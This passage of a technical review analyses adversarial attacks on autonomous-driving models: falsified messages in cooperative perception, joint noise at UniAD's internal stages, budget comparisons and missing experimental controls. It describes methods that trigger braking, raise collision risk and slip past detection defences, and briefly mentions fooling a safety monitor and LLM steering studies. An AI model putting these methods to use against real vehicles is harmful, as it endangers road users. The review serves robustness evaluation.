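Additional honest cars weaken the effect of a malicious message. With two attackers among four cars, precision fell to 28.3% when the attackers optimised their noise together, compared with 39.0% when each ignored the other. Joint optimisation made the attack stronger, but both attackers added their noise at the same stage rather than at successive stages.

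Tu and colleagues also reduced the computing time by reusing the noise from the previous frame, shifting it to follow the attacker's movement and updating it with a single gradient step. Attacking without knowledge of the victim's model was much harder. Noise computed on a substitute model lowered precision only from 82.2% to 81.3%, because two networks trained for the same task can represent the same scene with different numbers. Noise from a substitute trained to imitate intercepted messages lowered precision to 72.5%.

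Later attacks relaxed more of these limits. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) assumes that the attacker owns one of the cars and controls its software. The car has a valid identity, so authentication does not stop it. If all cars run the same perception model, the attacker can study the copy in its own car, so white-box knowledge of that model is plausible. The attacker does not know how the victim tracks vehicles, predicts their motion or plans its route.

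The attack shifts the apparent position of a real vehicle by up to half a metre per frame. The victim's tracker gradually accepts the false positions, and its predictor may then forecast a lane change that never happens. In a simulator where the victim's car reacted to what it perceived, attacks of this kind caused unnecessary braking in 75% of scenarios. Attacks that moved an approaching vehicle out of the victim's predicted path raised the risk of collision in 40% of scenarios.

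Such small shifts also evade existing defences. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) proposed a defence in which honest cars compare their observations. It detected 91.5% of attacks in simulation, with 3% false alarms. Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested five defences, including this one, against their subtler attack, and each detected fewer than 13% of cases. Their own defence, which examines features around the objects that matter most for the victim's driving, detected 58% to 84% of cases, with 5% false alarms.

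Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, attacked fleets whose cars use different sensors and models, with a translation step between them. They scale the budget to the receiving car's own features:

$$|\delta_i| \le \epsilon \cdot \max\big(|f_i|,\, \bar f\big),$$

where $f_i$ is the receiving car's feature at that position and $\bar f$ the average absolute size of its features. If the average is 0.2 and epsilon is 1, a feature of 3 allows a change of 3, and a feature of 0 allows a change of 0.2. This makes budgets comparable between models, but an epsilon of 1 is large. On a system called HEAL, random noise of that size already lowered precision from 86.6% to 74.4%.

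Under this budget, 50-step PGD with one step size for all features left HEAL's precision at 82.2%, making it a weaker attack than random noise. The gradient was zero for more than 99% of the numbers in the message, and the shared step size was too small to use the large budgets of the few that mattered. A version of PGD with step sizes matched to the budgets lowered precision to 27.7%.

Wang, Liu and colleagues then trained a network in advance to produce the noise in one pass, without labels or gradients during the attack. It reduced HEAL's precision to 20.0% and took 2 milliseconds per frame on an embedded computer. The strongest PGD attack took between 2.3 and 28.6 seconds, which is too slow because a car has to send its message within about a tenth of a second. On recordings from real vehicles and roadside sensors, the trained network lowered HEAL's precision from 74.4% to 29.0%.

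The attack also made the victim miss 39% of the objects that only its own sensors had detected, so a false message can override a car's own detections. The attack was less successful on a system that sends entries from a fixed codebook instead of continuous numbers, reducing precision only from 87.6% to 70.9%.

These studies show that someone could realistically alter an intermediate representation in a shared system in time to affect its output, but not that anyone could realistically carry out the full joint attack, which perturbs several at once. A participant in cooperative perception and an attacker on the link between a phone and a server can each change data at only one point in the victim's model. To add noise at successive interfaces, an attacker would need something like a model split across a car, a roadside computer and a data centre, with access to both links.

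### Compromised software in the car

UniAD's five stages form one network, and its intermediate representations don't have to leave the car's computer. An attacker would need control of software inside the car to change them. With that much control, the attacker could probably replace the planned route or the steering command directly, without calculating any gradients.

Subtle noise inside the model would suit an intruder with narrower access or a reason to hide. If the stages ran as separate programs, for example, the intruder might control only the one that passes on the tracker's results. Corrupting perception could also defeat a safety monitor that relies on the same detections. If a stationary car were missing from them, the monitor would not flag a route through it.

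*RobustE2E* includes a physical test of a software intrusion, using a small robot car on a model road layout of about six square metres. The simulated intruder changed the camera images after the software had received them, and the car veered off course at junctions. The noise was added to the input of a simple model that turns images directly into target coordinates, so the test is evidence that compromised software is dangerous in general, but not evidence about noise added between stages.

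### The realism objection

In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) object that studies such as the module-wise attack often assume "unrealistic white-box access". The module-wise attacker needs access to the separate modules to inject noise and to the gradients to optimise it. The attackers in *AD2* cannot inspect or query the driving model and interfere only with its cameras.

In one attack, sound waves disturb a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. Sahu and colleagues simulated this blur on a single 1,130-metre route. When they blurred every frame, the driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, fell from 100 to 0.13 for one model and from 74.2 to 1.5 for another. This strengthens the objection, because an attacker who can achieve so much from outside has little reason to break into a model's interfaces. But a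 person can easily notice the blur, and the results for their other attacks were erratic. With moderate electromagnetic interference, one model scored 100 when they disturbed every fourth frame, but 21.6 when they disturbed only every eleventh.

The objection is valid against claims about practical risk. An attacker who owns a car with the same model could plausibly have white-box knowledge, but the work on UniAD does not show how an attacker would gain write access to four internal interfaces at once.

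A worst-case test doesn't require an attacker who can change intermediate representations. *RobustE2E* presents its white-box attacks as a way to measure worst-case robustness, and its tests of one noise term at a time can help developers find weak interfaces. Noise on the agent features harmed the planned route more than noise on the images did, but image noise did more harm to the motion and occupancy forecasts. Developers might therefore add a consistency check where the tracker passes its results to later stages, or train those stages to tolerate errors in the results. An input-only attack disturbs all the stages together, which makes it harder to tell which one caused an error in the route.

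This use of the test depends on the perturbation budgets. *RobustE2E* used the same limit everywhere, but that limit may be tiny for an image and substantial for a feature. A different scale could therefore reverse the ranking. Before acting on the ranking, developers would need to repeat the test with budgets matched to each interface and check whether a real input could produce anything like the harmful noise.

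## What noise at later stages can add: a first-order account

A joint attack should do at least as well as an input-only attack even on a model whose interfaces are no weaker than its cameras. Let $L(\delta_0, \dots, \delta_{n-1})$ be the attack's objective as a function of all the noise terms, and let $\epsilon_k$ be the budget of $\delta_k$. If the model, the scene, the objective and the image budget $\epsilon_0$ stay the same, then

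$$\max_{\|\delta_0\| \le \epsilon_0} L(\delta_0, 0, \dots, 0) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta_k\| \le \epsilon_k \text{ for all } k} L(\delta_0, \dots, \delta_{n-1}).$$

The right-hand side is a maximum over a larger set, which includes every attack allowed on the left. This argument doesn't depend on any property of driving models or neural networks. A joint attack will therefore almost automatically beat an input-only attack with the same image budget. The size of the gap and the reason for it are more informative.

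The inequality applies only to the quantity that both attackers maximise, so a joint attack on the summed loss can produce a smaller planning error than an input-only attack on the planning loss. The two sides can also be equal, for example when the objective is the planning loss and the only interface noise is on UniAD's predicted states of road users.

### Why an actual run can fall short

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, uses the inclusion argument as a sanity check. If an attack's success rate ever falls when it is allowed more distortion, the attack is probably flawed.

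The argument compares the best possible attacks, but PGD is a local search and may find neither of them. Extra noise terms change the search path and can lead to a worse local maximum. They can also make a step overshoot, as in the second scalar example above. The interface noise starts at random values, and each sign step moves nearly every entry by the full step size, so the run cannot leave an interface unperturbed even where zero noise would be best.

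The guide recommends doubling the number of iterations to see whether the attack improves, and trying at least ten random starting points. For image classifiers with a budget of 8 brightness levels and steps of one level, it says white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations. Wang and colleagues report results for only ten iterations, although their steps are larger.

An attacker can also make the inclusion argument hold for an actual run by running the input-only attack first, starting the joint attack from the resulting image noise with zeros at every interface, and keeping the best noise seen at any point. The joint attack then cannot end with a lower loss than the input-only attack. The guide's advice to compare attacks example by example also helps here, because an average over many scenes can hide scenes where the joint run did worse.

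### How small perturbations accumulate

In *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, Park and Lee (2021) calculated how much each noise term contributes when the noise is small. They studied image classifiers with noise at several layers, but the calculation also applies to a chain of stages.

Let $e_i$ be the total deviation from the clean values in what stage $i+1$ receives. At the start, $e_0 = \delta_0$. Each stage multiplies the incoming deviation by its Jacobian, and the attacker then adds the next noise term:

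$$e_i = J_i\, e_{i-1} + \delta_i + \text{higher-order terms}.$$

After one stage the deviation is approximately $J_1\delta_0 + \delta_1$, and after two it is $J_2 J_1 \delta_0 + J_2 \delta_1 + \delta_2$. Continuing to the end of the chain, where the attacker adds no further noise, gives the accumulated perturbation of the output:

$$\Delta z_n \approx \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} J_n J_{n-1} \cdots J_{k+1}\, \delta_k.$$

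The formula multiplies each noise term by the Jacobians of all later stages and adds the results. Park and Lee adapted it from *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020), which traces random noise through a network in the same way. They assume the second derivatives are finite and the noise is small. The terms they drop contain products of noise values, and the product of two values of 0.01 is only 0.0001.

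The change in the loss follows by multiplying $\Delta z_n$ by the gradient at the output. By the chain rule, this gives

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} g_k^{\top} \delta_k,$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient of the loss at the point where $\delta_k$ enters. Under an l-infinity budget, the attacker does best by setting every entry of $\delta_k$ to plus or minus $\epsilon_k$, with the same sign as the gradient. That term then contributes $\epsilon_k$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which is its l1 norm. The largest gain is therefore

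$$\Delta L_{\max} \approx \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \epsilon_k \,\|g_k\|_1.$$

For the summed loss, the vectors $q_k$ from the adjoint recursion replace $g_k$.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows that, for any norm, the gain equals the budget times the dual norm of the gradient. The l1 norm is the dual of the l-infinity norm, and the l2 norm is its own dual. For a gradient of $(3, -4)$ and a budget of 0.1, the gain is 0.7 under the l-infinity norm and 0.5 under the l2 norm.

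The formula also explains why random noise is much weaker. Suppose a query has 256 numbers and the gradient has the same magnitude, $c$, for each. Optimised noise changes the loss by $256\,\epsilon c$. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most contributions cancel, and the typical change is only $16\,\epsilon c$ and is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

To first order, the gain from a joint attack is the sum of the gains from attacking each place alone. Any interaction between noise terms comes from the higher-order terms. In the first scalar example, the formula predicts a gain of 0.60 instead of the actual 0.716, mostly because it omits curvature that affects each noise term even when it is applied alone. Halving both budgets would halve the first-order gain but cut the interaction to about a quarter, so interaction matters less as the noise gets smaller.

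Wang and colleagues attribute the severe planning errors under their attack to errors that accumulate from module to module. Such accumulation happens even in a purely linear model, where the noise terms do not interact. To find out whether noise at one stage makes noise at another more harmful, a tester would have to run the attack with each noise term alone and compare the sum of those gains with the gain from using them all together.

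How well the first-order account holds at realistic budgets has to be tested by experiment. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that higher-order terms can dominate for perturbations that are not infinitesimal, although the first-order term was larger in their experiments on image classifiers. The account may be less accurate for UniAD, because derivatives don't predict the jump that occurs when image noise adds or removes a detected road user.

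### A linear example

A chain of two linear stages shows how the gains add, because the formula is exact when there are no higher-order terms. Let

$$z = (2x_1,\; 0.1x_2), \qquad y = z_1 + 4z_2,$$

and let the attacker try to raise $y$ with an l-infinity budget of 0.1 at the input, at the interface or at both.

The gradient of $y$ at the interface is $(1, 4)$. Passing it back through the first stage gives $(2, 0.4)$ at the input. The l1 norms are 5 and 2.4, so noise at the interface can add 0.50 to $y$, noise at the input can add 0.24, and both together can add 0.74.

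Interface noise is stronger here because of the second coordinate. The output is very sensitive to $z_2$, but the first stage shrinks any change in $x_2$ to a tenth of its size. Input noise can therefore change $z_2$ by only 0.01, while interface noise can change it by 0.1. In other chains, input noise is stronger. For example, in the background section's chain of tripling and squaring, a small amount of noise changes the output three times as much at the input as at the interface.

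### Sharing one budget

In the linear example, the joint attack gains three times as much as the input-only attack, but it also uses two budgets of 0.1 instead of one. A fairer comparison limits the total. The result depends on how the limit counts the two amounts:

| Rule | Input budget | Interface budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 0.100 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Two full budgets | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.740 |
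| Sum of 0.1, split equally | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.370 |
| Sum of 0.1, best split | 0 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| Sum of squares of 0.01, best split | 0.043 | 0.090 | 0.555 |

The attacker gains 2.4 per unit of budget at the input and 5 per unit at the interface. If the two budgets must add up to 0.1, the best "joint" attack therefore puts the whole budget at the interface and leaves the input unperturbed.

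If the squares must add up to 0.01, the best split is in proportion to the l1 norms, and the gain is

$$0.1\sqrt{2.4^2 + 5^2} \approx 0.555.$$

Spreading the noise now helps a little, partly because the two budgets under this rule add up to about 0.133, a third more than the sum rule allows.

The full joint attack gained 0.50 more than the input-only attack. Under the sum rule, 0.26 of this comes from moving the noise to a more sensitive place, and the other 0.24 comes from having more noise. The effect of extra noise grows with the number of places. With five equally sensitive places and a full budget at each, the joint attack gains five times as much as an attack on any single place. This advantage disappears under the sum rule and shrinks to a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, under the squares rule.

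A larger total budget can thus account for much of a joint attack's advantage. Wang and colleagues compare their five noise terms with two attacks that perturb only the images, without matching the total budget. A useful control would be to raise the image budget of the input-only attack until it does as much damage as the joint attack. In the linear example, that takes an input budget of about 0.31.

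Before matching totals, the tester also has to scale each budget to the typical size of the numbers it limits. If the first stage of the example multiplied its results by ten, and the second stage divided them by ten, the sum rule would move the whole budget from the interface to the input.

### Noise terms that cancel

The first-order gains add up because the attacker calculates all the noise terms from the same loss at the same point. Noise terms found in separate searches can reduce each other's effect.

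Suppose image noise can shift the planned route by up to a metre to either side, and interface noise can do the same. The attacker maximises the squared distance from the original route, so each attack alone reaches a loss of 1. Combining attacks found by separate searches gives a loss of 4 if they shift the route in the same direction, but 0 if they shift it in opposite directions. A joint search avoids this conflict because the gradients for both noise terms depend on the route's current position and so have the same sign.

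The first-order formula fails when the loss is at its minimum before the attack, because every gradient is zero and the formula predicts no gain. This happens with a squared-distance loss when an attacker has no ground truth and uses the model's own clean output as the reference. Such an attack must start from a random perturbation to make any progress.

Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, measured cancellation between image and text changes in models that take an image and a sentence. Their separate attack replaced one word and changed each pixel by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels, choosing each change with the other input unaltered. They then compared the directions in which the two changes moved the model's internal representation. The angles between these directions were spread from 0 to 180 degrees.

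If two changes each move the representation by a distance of 1 at an angle $\beta$ to each other, together they move it by $2\cos(\beta/2)$. At 60 degrees this is 1.73. At 120 degrees it is 1, so the second change adds no distance, and at larger angles the two changes together move the representation less than either would alone.

Their remedy, Co-Attack, chooses the word first and then optimises the image noise with the new sentence in place. The objective for the image noise pushes the representation away from where the new sentence alone had put it and, with three times the weight, away from the original representation. With Co-Attack, most of the angles were below 90 degrees.

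One test used visual entailment, in which the model decides whether a sentence follows from an image, contradicts it or does neither. These are the attacks' success rates on two models, ALBEF and TCL:

| Attack | ALBEF | TCL |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 77.30% | 72.47% |
| Image and text, chosen separately | 70.57% | 66.46% |
| Co-Attack | 79.27% | 76.43% |

The separate attack had more freedom than the image-only attack and still did worse, so it failed the sanity check described above. Cancellation may not be the only reason. The image-only attack maximised the classifier's own loss, while the separate attack pushed the output away from its clean value. When Zhang, Yi and Sang used the same kind of objective for all the attacks on ALBEF, adding the text change raised the success rate from 42.28% for the image alone to 52.72% for both.

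Co-Attack did not always outperform the separate attack either. When ALBEF had to find the right caption for MSCOCO photographs, the separate attack made the top result wrong in 60.54% of cases, compared with 58.84% for Co-Attack. A later attack, *VLATTACK* (2023), also coordinates the two inputs. It goes through a list of altered sentences and uses each one to update the image noise further.

UniAD's noise terms enter one after another, rather than side by side like an image and a sentence, but the same conflict can arise if each term is optimized on its own loss.

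### Which internal changes an input could cause

In the linear example, an input budget of 0.1 lets $z_1$ change by up to 0.2 and $z_2$ by up to 0.01. The best interface noise, $(0.1, 0.1)$, exceeds the limit on $z_2$. Producing it from the input would require changing $x_2$ by 1, ten times the budget. If the total change at the interface had to stay within these limits, a joint attack could gain only 0.24, the same as the input-only attack. The joint attack's additional strength therefore comes entirely from internal states that no allowed input produces.

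Small changes to an image can greatly change a model's internal features. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes an attack by Sabour and colleagues that perturbs one image, within an l-infinity budget, until its features at a chosen layer resemble those of an image from another class. When Sabour and colleagues converted these features back into pictures, the pictures looked like the second image. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) uses a similar method that lets the attacker choose any set of features as the target.

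Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, combined this kind of search with noise on an intermediate representation. Their Latent Attack repeats two steps:

1. PGD on the features at one layer finds a harmful change within a latent budget.
2. PGD on the image, within the usual image budget, brings the image's features as close as possible to the harmful ones.

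They set the latent budget in proportion to the average shift that ordinary adversarial images cause at that layer, measured by the largest change in any feature. The linear example shows why the size of this budget matters. With a latent budget of 0.1, the first step targets a feature change of $(0.1, 0.1)$. The closest change an input perturbation can produce is $(0.1, 0.01)$, which raises $y$ by 0.14, less than the 0.24 from a direct input attack. The direct attack shifts the features by $(0.2, 0.01)$, so the latent budget under their rule would be about 0.2. With that budget, the second step reaches $(0.2, 0.01)$ and matches the direct attack.

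Latent Attack delivers only a perturbed image, so a perfect input-only attack would do at least as well. It can win only by finding image noise that ordinary PGD misses. Kumari and colleagues tested it on classifiers already trained to resist PGD. The table gives accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Dataset | Latent Attack | PGD | PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.78% | 92.52% | 100 |
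| CIFAR-100 | 22.87% | 23.01% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.46% | 47.41% | 10 |

Latent Attack shows a clear advantage only on MNIST. On closely related models in the same paper, running PGD for 100 steps instead of 10 lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, more than Latent Attack gained on either dataset. The figures for Latent Attack also come from whichever layer worked best, which was an early one in each case.

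Kumari and colleagues also perturbed the features directly, without looking for an image that could produce them. The classifiers generally resisted this noise less well than noise on the image, and their resistance mostly fell as the noise was added deeper, until the last few layers. In the split-computing experiments, deeper layers were harder to attack, but those experiments used the same epsilon at every layer, while Kumari and colleagues scaled theirs to the shifts that real attacks cause. Noise of a realistic size can still point in a direction that no allowed image produces, which would explain how a classifier can resist noise on the image better than noise on its features.

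A tester could try the same two steps on UniAD by finding harmful noise on the agent features and then searching for image noise of at most 8 brightness levels that reproduces it. A close match would expose a weakness that someone could exploit through the cameras, while a poor match would be weaker evidence that no such image noise exists, since the search might have missed it.

The alternative is to restrict the interface noise from the start. *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020) uses a training method by Balunović and Vechev that does this. At each layer, the method calculates a region containing everything the allowed inputs can produce, and searches for harmful features only inside it.

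The region usually also contains points that no input can produce. Suppose two features are $z_1 = x$ and $z_2 = -x$, the input noise is at most 0.1, and the attacker wants to raise $z_1 + z_2$. This sum is zero for every input. But if the tester records only the range of each feature, the region is a square that includes $(0.1, 0.1)$, and the attack appears to gain 0.2. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) reports the same problem in practice, finding that strong attacks on the features are easy to find when the region fits the reachable points loosely.

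The problem is more acute for language models because their inputs are discrete. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, studied steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its internal states. Each prompt produces a single point in a continuous space, and they proved that a steered state almost surely matches none of these points. They also ran a search that reconstructs a prompt from internal states by trying every token in turn. On three small models, the search recovered the prompts from unsteered states but found no match for steered states, even at the first token.

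The theorem rules out only exact matches, and a state very close to the steered one could have the same effect. It also applies poorly to camera images, whose pixel values can vary almost continuously. In the linear example, enough input noise can produce any change at the interface, so only the budget limits which changes are possible.

Noise that no input can reproduce may still help predict which models are vulnerable to input attacks. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that the success of some attacks on weights or internal states correlated with the success of held-out input attacks.

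## What the experiments on driving models found

Wang and colleagues ran three attacks on UniAD, using the validation split of nuScenes. The universal attack added the same noise pattern to every camera image, and the image-specific attack computed new noise for each input. Both could change the images by at most 8 brightness levels. The team adapted these two from attacks on simpler models that turn images directly into a driving decision, because nobody had yet attacked a driving model with several stages. The third, the joint attack, ran for ten iterations and perturbed four interfaces as well as the images.

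| Measure | No attack | Universal image noise | Image-specific noise | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning error | 1.09 m | 1.31 m | 2.90 m | 5.37 m |
| Collision rate | 0.32% | 0.45% | 2.27% | 4.33% |
| Tracking score (AMOTA) | 0.367 | 0.231 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| Identity switches in tracking | 442 | 224 | 325 | 2,706 |
| Map overlap, drivable area | 68.8% | 49.7% | 45.3% | 39.6% |
| Map overlap, lanes | 31.2% | 20.0% | 17.3% | 15.3% |
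| Motion forecast error | 0.73 m | 1.12 m | 1.42 m | 2.99 m |
| Occupancy overlap near the car | 64.0% | 32.9% | 24.9% | 17.6% |

Overlap is the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the total area they cover together. An identity switch occurs when the tracker confuses one road user with another.

The joint attack did the most damage on every measure in the table. It raised planning error by 4.28 metres, 2.4 times as much as image-specific noise did. The planned routes were over five metres off on average, but more than 95% of them hit no recorded obstacle.

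Universal noise cut the share of real road users that UniAD's tracker found from 45% to under 10%, but planning error rose by only 0.22 metres. In an open-loop test, the model can evidently miss most of the traffic and still plan a route close to the recorded one.

### Where the further harm arose

Image-specific noise alone had already ruined tracking. The tracker found only 5% of real road users, and the joint attack left that figure unchanged. We can locate the further harm by taking the joint attack's damage on each measure as 100% and calculating how much of it image-specific noise had already done:

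| Measure | Damage already done by image-specific noise |
|---|---|
| Tracking score | 98% |
| Map overlap, lanes | 87% |
| Occupancy overlap near the car | 84% |
| Map overlap, drivable area | 81% |
| Collision rate | 49% |
| Planning error | 42% |
| Motion forecast error | 31% |

The further harm is mostly in the motion forecasts and the route. MotionFormer and the planner both receive interface noise directly, so this is a plausible cause. The measures also explain part of the pattern, since a tracking score of 0.008 can hardly fall further, while an error in metres has no upper limit. They don't explain the occupancy result, because overlap could have fallen by another 25 percentage points but fell by only 7, even though OccFormer also receives interface noise.

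The mapping result is harder to explain. MapFormer produces the map before the attacker adds interface noise in that frame, so only the image noise can affect its output directly. Yet the joint attack degraded the map more than the image-specific attack did, even though both had the same image budget. Either the image noise must have differed between the two attacks, or noise from earlier frames must have reached the mapping stage.

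The joint attack's summed loss includes the mapping loss, which could have made the image noise more harmful to the map. Wang and colleagues do not say which loss the two image attacks maximised or how many steps they took. Noise carried between frames is a better explanation for the tracker, which keeps its queries from one frame to the next. Perturbed queries could have caused the eightfold rise in identity switches, but so could the tracking loss in the summed objective. MapFormer works from the bird's-eye-view grid, which the interface noise does not alter.

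The table fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that errors accumulate from stage to stage, but it fits equally well with a large effect from noise added just before the planner.

### Missing controls

The joint attack differs from the image-specific attack in where the noise enters and how much is added, and probably also in the loss and number of steps, so a single comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences.

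The most useful control would be an image-only attack with the same summed loss, the same ten steps and the same step size. Results from Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that the choice of loss could matter a great deal. They ran several image attacks on the planner DiffusionDrive, all with a budget of 8 brightness levels. Pushing the image encoder's features away from their clean values produced a collision rate of 1.0%, the same as no attack. Attacking the planner's internal training error produced a rate of 21.0%, and their own objective produced 38.4%. The last two attacks used the same optimisation loop, so changing the objective multiplied the collision rate by 1.8. The difference in the UniAD test was similar, with the joint attack's collision rate 1.9 times that of image-specific noise.

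The number of steps also matters. When Bouzidi and colleagues increased the iterations from five to ten on another planner, GTRS-Aug, the collision rate rose from 31.7% to 44.3%. These planners work differently from UniAD, so we cannot use the figures to determine how much of the UniAD gap comes from the objective or the number of steps. But they show that either could produce a gap of roughly that size without any interface noise.

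A second control, described in the previous section, would match the total budgets. Its outcome is hard to predict. On GTRS-Aug, raising the image budget from 2 to 8 brightness levels increased the collision rate from 30.4% to 50.6%, but raising it from 8 to 32 added only 3.8 points. If the effect of image attacks on UniAD levels off in the same way, no reasonable amount of extra image noise would match the joint attack, and the joint attack's advantage would come from perturbing the interfaces. Otherwise, the advantage may simply come from having more noise.

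The unstated interface budgets may have been large enough for almost any disturbance to break the later stages. Random noise at the interfaces, with the same limits as the optimised noise, would test whether the optimisation matters there. If random noise did nearly as much harm, the result would be better evidence of large budgets than of a weakness that only an attacker could exploit.

Another check takes less compute because it reuses the finished joint noise. The tester sets one of the five noise terms to zero and runs the model again. For instance, if the planning error stays above five metres without the image noise, the noise at the interfaces accounts for most of the damage. If the error falls back to three metres without the noise on the car's own intention, that term accounts for much of it.

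### Six attacks on two models

*RobustE2E* offers a closer comparison but not an independent one, since it shares two authors with the original paper. It tested the joint attack and five image attacks on UniAD and on ST-P3, an older camera-based model with one task each for perception, prediction and planning. Every attack had a limit of 0.2 at each stage it perturbed, and the iterative attacks took five steps. One iterative attack, MI-FGSM, adds momentum to repeated sign steps, so each step also uses the gradients from earlier steps.

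| Attack | UniAD tracking score | UniAD lane overlap | UniAD planning error | UniAD collision rate | ST-P3 planning error | ST-P3 collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.576 | 23.93% | 1.08 m | 0.00% | 1.58 m | 0.09% |
| PGD, l2 | 0.276 | 22.75% | 1.22 m | 0.00% | 1.56 m | 0.26% |
| PGD, l1 | 0.332 | 22.60% | 1.26 m | 0.39% | 1.70 m | 0.43% |
| FGSM | 0.116 | 20.16% | 2.05 m | 0.00% | 1.58 m | 0.51% |
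| PGD, l-infinity | 0.068 | 18.82% | 2.33 m | 1.14% | 3.37 m | 1.15% |
| MI-FGSM | 0.061 | 18.73% | 2.41 m | 1.98% | 3.05 m | 0.56% |
| Joint attack | 0.048 | 18.94% | 2.68 m | 1.52% | 5.46 m | 6.67% |

*RobustE2E* ranks the joint attack first, MI-FGSM and l-infinity PGD next, and the other three last. On UniAD, the joint attack's lead is small. It raised planning error by 1.60 metres, compared with 1.25 for l-infinity PGD. That is a ratio of 1.3, down from 2.4 in the earlier test. The image attack now had the same number of steps and image limit as the joint attack, which may explain much of the change. The budgets also differ between the tests, so the two ratios are not directly comparable.

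MI-FGSM beat the joint attack on two UniAD measures, lane overlap and collision rate. The rule that a joint attack should do at least as well as an input-only attack applies to the objective being maximised, and neither attack maximises these measures directly. Adding momentum to the joint attack would make the comparison with MI-FGSM fairer.

Ordinary l-infinity PGD also reduced lane overlap slightly more than the joint attack did. In the earlier test, the joint attack had clearly damaged the map more than image-specific noise did. That difference disappeared when the image attack used PGD with matching steps, which supports the suspicion that the difference came from how the attackers computed the image noise rather than from noise at the interfaces.

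On ST-P3 the joint attack was by far the strongest, with a planning error of 5.46 metres and a collision rate of 6.67%. The very small image budget may be part of the reason. *RobustE2E* also tested ordinary image corruptions, which were not subject to the limit of 0.2, and found that random sensor-like noise raised ST-P3's planning error to 4.07 metres, more than any of the five image attacks did. A limit favours the joint attack if it keeps image attacks less harmful than everyday noise but allows a sizeable change to the features.

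A larger planning error did not always mean a higher collision rate. On UniAD, FGSM raised the planning error to 2.05 metres but left the collision rate at zero, while l1 PGD raised the error only to 1.26 metres and produced a collision rate of 0.39%.

*RobustE2E* concludes that models with more tasks are more robust, because UniAD's planning error rose by a smaller percentage than ST-P3's. This comparison is weak evidence, because the two models also differ in many other ways.

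Some of the numbers should be treated with caution. *RobustE2E* reports a clean tracking score of 0.576 for UniAD, compared with 0.367 in the earlier test, and a clean collision rate of zero, compared with 0.32%. Both papers name the nuScenes validation split, and *RobustE2E* does not explain the differences. FGSM did not change ST-P3's perception score of 38.11%, which may mean that the noise barely reached the model.

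The experiments also disagree about which norm produces the stronger attack. In *RobustE2E*, l2 noise was much weaker than l-infinity noise. When Zhang and colleagues attacked VAD in 2024, l2 noise raised its planning error from 0.73 to 1.24 metres, while l-infinity noise raised it only to 0.93. Their stated l2 limit was extremely loose, so the ranking probably reflects how each team converted its perturbation budgets between norms.

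### Noise at one place at a time

When *RobustE2E* perturbed UniAD in one place at a time, noise added before the motion forecast harmed the route more than noise added after it. Noise on the agent features did the most damage, ahead of noise on the images and on the map features.

Noise added to the car's own intention did not cause the largest deviation on average, even though it goes straight into the planner. It did cause the largest deviation in a scene that *RobustE2E* illustrates. The average result may be partly due to the number of values the attacker can change. The car's intention is a single query of 256 numbers, while the agent features for 20 road users contain 5,120. With the same limit on each number, the larger representation allows a larger total perturbation. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the map features contain 76,800 numbers and did less harm than the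 agent features.

*RobustE2E* concludes that detection and tracking are the most critical stages in driving, but its evidence supports only the narrower claim that UniAD's planned route is sensitive to the agent features when the perturbation limit is 0.2 at every stage. The benchmark does not compare the effect of the full joint attack with the sum of the effects of attacking each stage separately, so it does not show whether noise at one stage makes noise at another more harmful.

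### A lane-keeping agent with two modules

In *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Dinashi (2026) reached a different conclusion about where a pipeline is weakest. The agent in the thesis drives in CARLA and has two learned modules. A lane detector marks the lane in the camera image, and a steering predictor uses both the image and the marked lane to choose a steering angle.

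Dinashi ran FGSM and PGD under l-infinity limits and injected the noise at different points to compare the modules. One configuration also passed the lane detector's perturbed image to the steering predictor. Dinashi measured how often the car failed, how long it took to fail, and the steering error on fixed data, where errors cannot accumulate through the car's own movement.

The steering predictor was the main point of failure. Attacks on it quickly caused failures, while attacks on the lane detector needed much larger perturbation budgets for a comparable effect. Optimised noise increased the steering error by orders of magnitude, while random noise of the same size, a control missing from the UniAD experiments, had a negligible effect.

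The lane-keeping results probably disagree with *RobustE2E* because the two systems are built differently. In the lane-keeping system, the steering predictor is the last module and receives the camera image, so an attacker can directly perturb a large input to it. If the attacker perturbs only the lane detector's image, the steering predictor still receives a clean one. UniAD's planner never receives the raw images, and the noise closest to it covers only one short query. The lane-keeping test also allows a fairer comparison between modules, because both take camera images and a given perturbation budget can be comparable across them.

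Dinashi attacked the modules to find the weaker one, but did not jointly optimise a separate noise term for each. The results therefore show that the weakest stage depends on the design, but they do not measure what a joint attack on this agent would gain.

### Closed-loop tests of input attacks

No study has yet run the full joint attack in a closed loop. The available closed-loop tests all perturb inputs rather than intermediate representations, but they show how a model's errors turn into driving errors.

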